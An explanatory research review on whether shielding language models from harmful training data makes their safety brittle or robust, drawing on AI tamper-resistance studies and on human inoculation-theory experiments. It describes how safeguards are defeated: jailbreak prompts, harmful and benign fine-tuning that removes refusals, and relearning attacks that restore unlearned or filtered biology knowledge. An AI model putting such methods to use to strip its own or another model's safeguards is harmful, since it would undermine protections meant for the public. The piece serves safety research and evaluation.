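# Does shielding AI models from harmful content make their safety brittle or robust?

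## What does it mean to shield a model, and how is brittleness measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, scams, instructions for crimes, and scientific papers that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can handle this material in two broad ways. Shielding means keeping it out of the model's training data. Exposure means deliberately training the model on it, often with added context such as a warning label or an explanation of why the content is wrong.

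The choice of whether to shield a model matters because a model that is safe at release may not stay safe. Users try to trick it, companies retrain it for their own purposes, and some people retrain it to remove its safeguards. Safety is brittle if it fails under these pressures. Researchers disagree about whether shielding makes safety more or less brittle. Psychologists have a similar debate about people, in which inoculation theory holds that encountering weakened, refuted counterarguments helps a belief resist later attack.

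### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The model processes a vast collection of text, predicting each next fragment from the preceding text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" that contains a broad range of information. A base model continues whatever text it receives, but does not reliably answer questions or refuse to answer them.

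Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it turns the base model into something like an assistant. It changes the same weights as the earlier training, so anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model further. Many developers publish their weights for download, and others sell fine-tuning as a service.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on examples that include harmful requests followed by refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes the aim as a model that refuses harmful requests and stays helpful on harmless ones. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded input that gets past this training.

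### Where shielding happens, and what exposure looks like

Shielding can happen during pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining filtering removes chosen documents, or parts of them, before the model is trained on the text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. In one version of their filter, a word search picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a small classifier then selected which of those to delete. In sheltered fine-tuning, the developer uses only safe examples, with no harmful requests or attacks among them.

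Developers can shield a model from harmful content at one stage of training and expose it to such content at another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. The developers then trained one copy of the model on safety data and another for general ability, and used both to teach the final model. They left filters for individual harms to future work.

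Exposure takes more forms than shielding does. Suppose a web page falsely claims that a phone will charge in seconds inside a microwave oven. A pretraining filter would delete the page, and sheltered fine-tuning would include no requests for the tip. Raw exposure would leave the page in the training data unchanged. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately used raw exposure, mixing clean web text with increasing proportions of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion.

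Labelled exposure keeps the original wording and adds a warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a special marker for potentially unsafe content through harmful passages. They also rewrote harmful pages, turning an archive page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is so painful. The microwave page could become a similar conversation about a hoax that ruined people's phones.

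In refuted exposure, the text gives the tip and then explains that it is wrong because a microwave oven heats what is inside it and can make metal spark, and a phone has no part that turns microwaves into charge. A rewritten page may contain such a refutation, or it may only soften the subject or put it in context.

Models can also be exposed to harmful content through requests. A training example might pair a request for a post persuading people to microwave their phones with a refusal and a reason for it. Adversarial training uses requests designed to get past the refusal. The user might ask for the same post as a speech in a play, but the example still ends with the safe response.

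### The two claims

The case for shielding is that nobody can make a model reveal what it never learned. A companion article to EleutherAI's filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a question on the subject. This kind of protection is useful to EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases models openly, because a developer cannot monitor how a model is used or block its answers once other people have the weights.

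Other researchers argue that a model cannot reliably refuse what it does not understand. Maini and colleagues write that "removing risk isn't the same as building robustness". They compare training a model to raising children, who first encounter violence and injustice in classrooms and at home, where adults can explain them. Li and colleagues add that people often say toxic things because they do not know the many ways a remark can be toxic. They suggest that a model with a fuller understanding of toxicity may be easier to steer away from it.

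Both camps think that fine-tuning alone is a weak way to make a model safe, because it tends to cover up what pretraining has taught without removing it. They draw opposite conclusions about pretraining, but their claims could both be true, because one is about what an attacker can extract from a model and the other is about how a model responds to a request.

### Robust to what?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes robust systems as ones that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". Testers can try only some circumstances, and results from one kind often don't carry over to others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety measures that seem to withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others. Calling a model robust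 is therefore not very informative without specifying what it is robust to. Research on shielding and exposure relies mainly on six classes of test.

| Class of test | What the tester does | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | Words a harmful request so as to get past the refusal | Ordinary use |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | Places harmful questions and their answers before the real request | Ordinary use |
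| Interference with internal activity | Alters the signals inside the model as it runs | The weights |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the model further on harmful material | The weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains the model further on harmless material, then checks its safety again | The weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Harmful information in the prompt | Supplies a text that contains the answer, then asks for it | Ordinary use |

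The list of attacks includes benign fine-tuning because a company can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to when it adapts the model to its own work. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this accidental tampering in *TamperBench*. Maini and colleagues tested for it with school mathematics problems, and O'Brien and colleagues with text from Wikipedia.

The last test in the table measures how much having the source text helps a model answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked their models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The difference matters for any chatbot that can search the web, because it can look up what its training left out.

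The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst behaviour possible, so a model that passes any of these tests may still fail against a better attack. Casper and colleagues note that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. For fine-tuning attacks, it is therefore more useful to measure how much fine-tuning and data the attacker needs.

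### Attack success rate

The most common measure of brittleness is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model.

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, once each, and the judge counts 30 harmful answers. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. Now suppose the tester tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance, the probability that all ten fail is 0.85 to the tenth power, about 0.20, so the success rate rises to roughly 80%. But if 30 of the requests always work and the other 170 never do, the rate stays at 15% however often the tester tries. Two models with the same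 single-attempt rate can therefore have very different success rates when an attacker makes repeated attempts.

The judge's errors also change the figure. If it wrongly flags one in ten of the 170 safe answers, 17 more count as harmful and the 15% becomes 23.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A drop from 40% to 10% within one study, with the same requests, attempts and judge, is decent evidence that something improved, but the same difference between two papers may mean nothing. Even a consistent judge measures only text, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that research on automated judges does not establish that their scores capture real harm.

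A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of zero, so testers also send harmless requests that sound harmful and count how many it refuses. Maini and colleagues used 300 such requests.

### Relearning cost

Relearning means regaining removed or missing knowledge through further training. Its difficulty is the amount of training an attacker needs to restore that knowledge. Casper and colleagues list several ways to measure this, including training steps (single rounds of adjustment to the weights), tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text), computing power and human effort. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the computing power needed to restore an ability that filtering removed.

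In an invented example, a multiple-choice test on a dangerous subject has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. An ordinary model scores 65%, while two protected models each score 25%. One protected model learned the subject and then went through unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge a model already has. The other was never trained on the subject. An attacker fine-tunes both on the same papers until they score 60%, which takes 100 steps for the first model and 5,000 for the second. At 30,000 tokens a step, that is 3 million tokens for the first and 150 million for the second. The second model therefore needs 50 times as much training to reach 60%, even though both had the same score before the attack.

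If both attacks had stopped after 50 steps, the two models might have seemed equally robust. To avoid this problem, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) measures harmfulness at intervals through 3,375 steps of harmful fine-tuning, compares it with that of an undefended version of the same model, and plots the results as "cost curves". The experiment tests a prediction that defences that work early in an attack will work less well as it continues.

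Even when the ratio is large, the cost in money may be small. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and those contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

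Measured robustness also depends on who does the testing. Papers that propose defences added after pretraining often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps. The field had no standard test, so Hossain and colleagues set out to build one.

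### Knowledge and propensity

A tester may be trying to bring out either knowledge or a propensity in a model. Knowledge means precise facts or skills that the model can use, such as a laboratory method for growing a virus. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues observe that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a model can show a propensity without any precise knowledge. For example, a model that never read the microwave hoax can still write a persuasive post about microwaving phones when a user asks for one, because general fluency is enough. Fluency is not enough to produce the right temperatures and timings for a laboratory procedure. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that filtering protects against dangerous knowledge but does little about propensities.

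A model's safety can be brittle in propensity (what it is willing to do) but robust in knowledge (what it knows how to do). For example, suppose a developer filters virology out of a model's pretraining data and then gives it ordinary refusal training. A company later fine-tunes the model on harmless math problems, and it stops refusing requests. It now writes insults when asked. It also complies when asked how to grow a dangerous virus, but the method it gives is nonsense.

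Conversely, a model trained on unfiltered data may resist every jailbreak in a test but still retain its knowledge of virology. An attacker who can fine-tune the model may recover that knowledge with little effort.

This makes it hard to choose a judge. A judge that counts any willing answer as a success would mark the nonsense method as a dangerous failure, while one that checks the biology would mark it as harmless and might miss that the model had stopped refusing. Hossain and colleagues rate answers for compliance, specificity and convincingness, and a confident wrong answer could score well on all three. As a partial safeguard, they also exclude any attack that lowers the model's score on a test of general ability by more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model may agree to everything and be of little use.

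## Are human beliefs weaker when they have never been challenged?

The psychologist William McGuire argued in the early 1960s that some of people's most confident beliefs are also the easiest to overturn. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, which psychologists call selective exposure. A belief that nobody disputes therefore stays strong, but the person who holds it never practises defending it. In a 1962 article, McGuire called such beliefs "overprotected". He proposed making them more resistant by presenting the believer with counterarguments in a weakened form "that stimulates—without overcoming—his defenses". The idea came from vaccination. Someone raised in a germ-free environment may seem healthy but has little resistance to a virus, and a weakened dose can build that resistance.

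McGuire studied beliefs, which are closer to a model's propensities than to its knowledge. His participants had no dangerous information for an attacker to extract.

### Threat, refutation and support

McGuire tested two kinds of defence, both short texts. A refutational defence mentions some arguments against a belief and refutes them in detail. A supportive defence gives only arguments in favour of the belief.

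He thought that a refutational defence makes the refuted arguments less plausible and also creates a sense of threat, because the person realises that the belief is open to attack. The threat motivates the person to look for more arguments in the belief's favour. A supportive defence creates no threat, so people feel that it states the obvious and make little use of it.

A refutational defence is the human version of refuted exposure, and a supportive defence resembles sheltered fine-tuning. The attack, a one-sided case against the belief, corresponds to raw exposure.

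To test the theory, McGuire needed beliefs that his participants had rarely heard questioned. He called these cultural truisms and found them in health advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), at least 75% of the students McGuire surveyed marked the strongest possible agreement with his truisms.

One early study cast doubt on the assumption that people have no arguments against a truism. *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) gave students five minutes to write arguments against several statements, and they wrote about as many against truisms as against more disputed claims. However, thinking of an objection is easier than answering one, and the students were not asked to answer theirs. Writing the objections also tended to move the students' opinions towards them, and more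 students had changed their minds a week later.

### The 1961 experiment

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compared the two defences in an experiment with 168 psychology students. McGuire told them they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. In a single two-hour session, the students read passages of about 600 words, underlined the key clause in each paragraph, and later marked their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale.

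Each attack made two arguments against a truism, such as the advice to see a doctor every year. One pair of arguments against yearly visits was that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The other pair was that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to delay seeing a doctor about new symptoms until the next check-up. A refutational defence rebutted one pair. McGuire could then attack with the same pair or with the other one, which was new to the student.

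With no defence and no attack, the average belief score was 12.44. An attack without any defence lowered it to 9.94, a loss of 2.50 points. The share of this loss that a defence prevented is the score after both defence and attack, minus 9.94, divided by 2.50. When the defence refuted the same arguments that the attack then used, the score was 12.16, so the defence prevented (12.16 − 9.94) / 2.50, or 89%, of the loss.

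| Defence before the attack | Arguments in the attack | Average belief afterwards | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either pair | 9.94 | 0% |
| Refutation | Same as those refuted | 12.16 | 89% |
| Refutation | New | 9.96 | 1% |
| Support | New | 10.54 | 24% |
| Refutation and support | Same as those refuted | 11.51 | 63% |
| Refutation and support | New | 11.25 | 52% |

Refutation alone gave excellent protection against the arguments it covered and almost none against others. Supportive arguments alone had no statistically significant effect. Together, the two defences prevented about half of the damage from new arguments. McGuire proposed that the refutation gave students a reason to take the supportive material seriously.

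Before any attack, the supportive defence seemed to work best. Students who read it and whose belief was not then attacked had an average belief score of 13.48, compared with 11.30 for those who read only a refutation. Vinson reports that McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Someone who measured only the strength of the belief before an attack would have chosen a defence that protected it poorly.

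These percentages are rough because the smallest groups contained only 24 people. Students who read a refutation and then an attack held the belief more strongly on average (12.16) than students who read only the refutation (11.30). An attack is unlikely to strengthen a belief, so this difference may be largely due to chance.

McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack. He expected this to work better than giving it beforehand, but the order made little difference. When a refutation came after the attack, belief was 12.31 if the refutation answered the arguments used in the attack and 9.62 if it answered others. Part of the benefit may come from reading the answer to an argument, even if the person has had no chance to build up resistance.

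### Does the protection extend to new arguments?

McGuire and a colleague, Papageorgis, had recently run another experiment in which protection did extend to new arguments. The Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021) quotes their abstract, which describes greater resistance to the refuted arguments and to "alternative arguments against the given belief".

Vinson gives figures for an experiment that matches this one, although he credits it to McGuire alone. When people had no prior defense, an attack lowered their average belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Among people who had read refutations of arguments different from those in the attack a week earlier, the average fell only to 8.70. The refutations prevented 40% of the drop, compared with 1% in the single-session experiment.

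McGuire thought the week's delay explained the difference. People have little practice defending a truism, so they need time to find arguments for it. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a while after a refutation, then decline as the motivation to find arguments faded. His combined defence fits this account because it supplied the supporting arguments immediately, so people didn't need the delay.

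Another experiment that Vinson describes suggests that some protection can appear without a delay. Refutations prevented about 30% of the damage from new arguments and 60% of the damage from the arguments they had refuted. Neither result was statistically significant, because the attack had done little damage.

There is only weak evidence that people go on to build their own arguments. In the one-week experiment, people who had read refutations wrote somewhat more arguments against the attack than those who had not, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Judges rated the quality of their arguments at 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for those who had not read refutations. Vinson questions even this small difference because the judges were high-school teachers with no training in the task.

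### Replication after sixty years

McGuire published too few statistics for other researchers to calculate the exact size of his effects. *Sixty Years Later*, a 2023 paper by Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, repeated his first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using preregistered methods and analysis. The researchers had trouble finding truisms, because none of McGuire's original health beliefs averaged the required 13 out of 15 in a pilot survey. They settled on one old belief, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one, about the importance of investing in education.

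The students read a refutational defence, a supportive defence or no defence, and then rated their beliefs. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack and rated their beliefs again. Belief fell by 1.40 points after the refutational defence, 2.40 after the supportive defence and 2.22 with no defence. The refutational defence reduced the loss by 37% compared with no defence.

Fransen and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's f. For two groups of equal size, f is half the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals vary). The effect was 0.26 compared with the supportive defence and 0.21 compared with no defence, which correspond to differences of about half and two-fifths of a standard deviation, respectively.

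After the attack, the refutational group's average rating was 11.51, compared with 10.91 for the undefended group. This 0.60-point advantage was smaller than the difference in how far the two groups' ratings fell, because the refutational group started slightly lower. The result also depended on the subject. For education, belief fell by 1.74 points with the refutational defence and 3.04 without it. For antibiotics, it fell by 1.06 and 1.40, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the arguments in the antibiotics texts, which were more than 60 years old, may have seemed out of date.

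A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which combined the results of many inoculation studies, found an effect size (f) of 0.21 compared with no treatment, the same as in the replication, but only 0.11 compared with supportive messages. Only about half of the studies made the second comparison, which is the closer parallel to the choice between refuted exposure and sheltered fine-tuning. Across the literature as a whole, refutation has a small advantage over supportive messages.

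### Prebunking

Most recent research on inoculation applies it to misinformation, under the name prebunking. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* gives two reasons for acting in advance. Fact-checks often fail to reach the people most likely to be misled, and a false claim can stay in memory after a correction. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes inoculation against a particular false claim from inoculation against a technique, such as emotional manipulation, that appears in many false claims.

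Both uses go beyond McGuire's original experiments. He doubted that his results would apply to controversial beliefs. Because people already know that others dispute these beliefs, he thought they would have more reason to use supportive arguments and might avoid refutations that reminded them of strong objections. The psychologist Sander van der Linden disagreed. According to 1619 Education, he came to see inoculation as a treatment as well as a preventive measure, and tested it on more than 2,000 people's beliefs about climate change.

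Fransen and colleagues point out that inoculation against manipulative techniques teaches people to recognise them, whereas McGuire tried to strengthen a particular belief. Someone may recognise that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

A harder test is whether people use the training without a reminder. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested a 90-second video about emotional manipulation. Technology companies had already shown the video to large audiences. Earlier trials on YouTube had asked viewers directly whether a post used emotional manipulation. In this study, participants instead scrolled through a simulated social media feed, watched either the video or an unrelated one, and continued scrolling.

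In two experiments with real tweets, the video had essentially no effect on which posts people liked or shared. It also had no reliable effect in a third experiment, which used posts that researchers had written to illustrate several kinds of manipulation. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only in the fourth experiment, where every post either used emotional manipulation or was a neutral version for comparison, and the reduction was small (0.16 standard deviations). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language in real tweets is not necessarily manipulative, so people in the first two experiments may have had good reason to ignore the training. That explanation does not apply to the third experiment, which suggests that people can learn to recognise a technique without applying the lesson when they see a wider mix of posts.

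There is less evidence about how long the benefits last. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes the effects of inoculation as relatively stable over time. But 35 of the 42 studies in the 2023 meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effects immediately. The meta-analysis is also disputed. In August 2025, Lu, Hu and colleagues published a *Correction* that changed their stated criteria to admit studies that had not assigned people to groups at random. Later that month, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues raised "serious concerns" about the work in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

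### Discernment or suspicion?

People who learn to doubt false claims may start to doubt true ones too. Suppose a reader judges ten true headlines and ten false ones, and dismisses six of the false headlines and two of the true ones. After training, the reader dismisses eight false headlines and four true ones. The reader has become more suspicious of true and false headlines alike, but is no better at telling them apart. Discernment would have improved if the reader had dismissed eight false headlines and still only two true ones.

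McGuire's early experiments could not show whether reading refutations improved people's judgement or made them generally distrust arguments against the belief. In the one-week experiment that Vinson describes, people who had read refutations rated the credibility of the attacking arguments at about 45 to 47 out of 70, compared with 54 for people who had not. Their ratings were lower by a similar amount whether or not the refutations had addressed those particular arguments, and either better judgement or general distrust could explain this.

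Critics later reanalysed experiments with Bad News and Go Viral!, two browser games that teach players about misinformation. They concluded that the games made people more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* also found no improvement in this ability. Players became more suspicious of headlines in only one of two test orders, and the effect disappeared when the researchers combined the results from both, so the test order may have caused it.

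The strongest reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a statistical method that measures discernment and suspicion separately. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that the original criticism rested on only eight studies. Van der Linden, a leading advocate of inoculation, co-wrote the larger analysis, but its size makes it better evidence than the earlier one.

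*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* supports the same conclusion. An inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at identifying false statements that favoured delaying climate action, without making them noticeably worse at judging true statements that favoured either action or delay.

Whether inoculation appears to work still depends on what is measured. Khimani's *Lessons learned* summarises experiments from Cornell University and MIT in which inoculation helped people identify emotionally manipulative headlines but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. People who were also prompted to consider accuracy did better at the second task.

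### What the theory would predict for a model

If the analogy with people held, researchers could expect the following results from trained models.

| Finding in people | Prediction for a model |
|---|---|
| An undefended truism is strong until an attack comes | A shielded model behaves well in ordinary use but gives way easily under attack |
| A one-sided attack weakens belief, while a refuted one can protect it | Refuted exposure makes safe behaviour more robust, and raw exposure makes it less so |
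| Refutation works best against the arguments it covers | Training on one kind of attack protects much less against others |
| Support and refutation together protect against new arguments | Adding examples of good behaviour, with reasons for it, extends the protection |
| Supportive arguments raise belief but protect it poorly | Safety scores before an attack are a poor guide to scores after it |
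| The best evidence shows more discernment without more suspicion | A well-trained model refuses more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones |
| McGuire expected protection to fade as motivation declined | Protection weakens with further training on other material |

The first two predictions are the most important for the choice between shielding and exposure. They apply to propensities and not to knowledge.

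The predictions could also fail because a model lacks the human processes behind them. People become overprotected by avoiding counterarguments, while a model's developer chooses what it is trained on. The model may still lack practice in responding to attacks, but we have no reason to assume it has the overconfidence McGuire attributed to people.

Threat is harder to reproduce in a model. McGuire's participants were supposed to feel that a belief was vulnerable and then spend days finding support for it. A model's weights normally stay fixed between the end of training and an attack, so the model can't build up support in the same way. Developers would have to supply the supporting arguments, as McGuire did in his combined defence, or have the model write them during training and then train it on them.

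Counterarguing has a closer parallel in AI models, since some write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could work through what is wrong with a manipulative request, but it may not do so unless training has encouraged it. Similarly, in the experiments on social media feeds, people who had learned to spot manipulation often failed to use the skill unprompted.

A false claim may still mislead a model when it is weakened by a refutation. People can read the claim as something to reject, but a model in pretraining learns to predict the words of both the claim and the refutation, and it might learn the falsehood. Inoculation prompting takes its name from McGuire's inoculation theory but works differently. Developers prompt the model to behave badly during training so that it does not do so later.

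Finally, McGuire tested only one kind of attack, an authoritative text full of counterarguments. A user who tries to argue a model out of a refusal is doing something similar. But many jailbreaks disguise the request instead, and adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights directly. Inoculation theory doesn't cover these attacks, so even a perfect replication with people would provide little evidence about whether a model's safety can withstand them.

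## Is dangerous knowledge harder to restore if it was never learned?

An attacker who has a model's weights can restore missing knowledge by training the model further, without having to trick it. The knowledge may be missing because the developer filtered it out of the pretraining data, or because the developer used unlearning to try to remove it after the model had learned it. If unlearning only hid the knowledge, the attacker only has to uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch, which should take much more training.

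The experiments that compare the two approaches concern knowledge, such as facts about viruses or medicine, and not propensities.

### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model briefly. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the next word of a text less probable instead of more probable. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity. It pushes that activity towards a random pattern when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps it much the same for other text. Both methods make the model answer wrongly, but wrong answers alone don't show whether the facts are gone or something is stopping the model from using them.

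Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. For example, after a model has unlearned 100 unrelated facts, the tester retrains it on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. The 80 facts don't reveal the 20, so if the model now gets those right, they must still have been in its weights. They tested several unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, on facts learned in pretraining, with models that still performed well on other tasks after unlearning. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that each model had before unlearning.

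Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. These points vary much more in some directions than in others. The dominant directions capture what many texts have in common, while the minor ones capture details of particular texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning moved the points mainly along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions.

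In their simplified theory, relearning reverses a share of roughly 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the movement in a given direction, where σ² is how much the points vary in that direction, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If σ² is 100 times as large in a dominant direction as in a minor one, an attack that has reversed 90% of the movement in the dominant direction has reversed only about 2% in the minor one. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes most of its changes in dominant directions, where an attacker can undo them fastest.

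### The best recent defences

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation so that unlearning has to rely on the minor ones. They combined MCU with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant directions from each update to the weights.

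They tested the methods on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Random guessing scores about 25%. They used Deeb and Roger's attack, and the last column below shows the share of the lost accuracy that it restored.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
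| None (original model) | 64.0% | – | – |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

The full combination left the model close to guessing even after the attack, and its score on a general knowledge test barely fell, from 65.1% to 64.5%. RMU lowered that score to 45.5%. Results on cybersecurity questions were similar but weaker, with accuracy rising from 25.9% to 31.6% after the attack. Unlearning can therefore be made harder to reverse, but Xiao and colleagues compared their method only with other kinds of unlearning, so we don't know how it would compare with filtering under a long attack.

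Other recent methods have done less well. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others in a test of forgetting invented facts, but it still did worse after the researchers retrained the model on those facts. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than older methods did, but still fell short of a model retrained from scratch without the data. As in McGuire's experiments, performance before an attack was a poor guide to performance after it.

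Low recovery after a relearning attack doesn't always mean that unlearning worked well. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest attack restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy to a model unlearned with RMU. Some other models recovered very little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities.

### Recovery after harmless training

An attacker may not need material on the forbidden subject to restore what a model has unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn questions about business, then undid the unlearning by training it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

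Researchers disagree about which harmless texts have this effect. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that includes training texts at three levels of relevance to the unlearned material. For a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books, the most relevant text describes Harry himself, the next describes wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The results suggested that more relevant text restores more knowledge.

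Yoon and colleagues point out that the texts differed in length, so some models had received more training than others. They repeated the comparison with the same number of training steps for every text and took the highest score from each run. Relevant text then lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as the description of Harry.

Researchers argue that whether training restores unlearned facts depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their topic. In one experiment, they had a model unlearn facts about ten invented authors, then tried to restore the authors' full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, restored none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different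 authors, in the same wording, restored the missing names within a few steps. Rewording the facts in many different ways before unlearning them made this kind of recovery much less likely.

Training on harmless data does not always restore unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples related to the unlearned subject fully restored knowledge of it, but unrelated examples did not. The form of the examples might explain the difference, but the experiments also used different unlearning methods.

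### How Deep Ignorance kept the knowledge out

The models in *Deep Ignorance* never learned most of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats and had a language model list their key terms. The filter then searched the pretraining documents for these terms, and about 92% of the documents passed.

The researchers made a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that failed the word search. The weak filter did the same in the main pretraining collection, where both removed 8.4% of documents. In a final stage of pretraining, which uses more instructive and specialist text, the weak filter deleted a document that failed the search only if the classifier also flagged it. The strong filter removed 9.4% of the documents in this stage and the weak filter 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the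 computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in the final stage. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models trained on some of them twice to reach the same total.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also adapted 1,076 questions to a format in which the model never sees the options together. For these, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

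In this second format, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but kept some ability to pick the right answer. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

### 10,000 steps of retraining

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the threat-related documents from which they had drawn the key terms. The training covered the documents twice, in about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights, a common method that takes less compute.

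The filtered models resisted this attack better than any model that had received only a later defence. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing defences. Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* treats one such run as enough to undo the filter, and estimates that the run would cost about $50 for an attacker who already had suitable documents.

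The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering best in earlier tests. It adds small components to a finished model and trains them to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text while making its activity on harmful text bear no resemblance to what it was before. In tests without fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well.

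O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, using the same method as in the main attack. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of the unwanted biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the training text could not have taught the models the answers, so any model that recovered them must have known them already.

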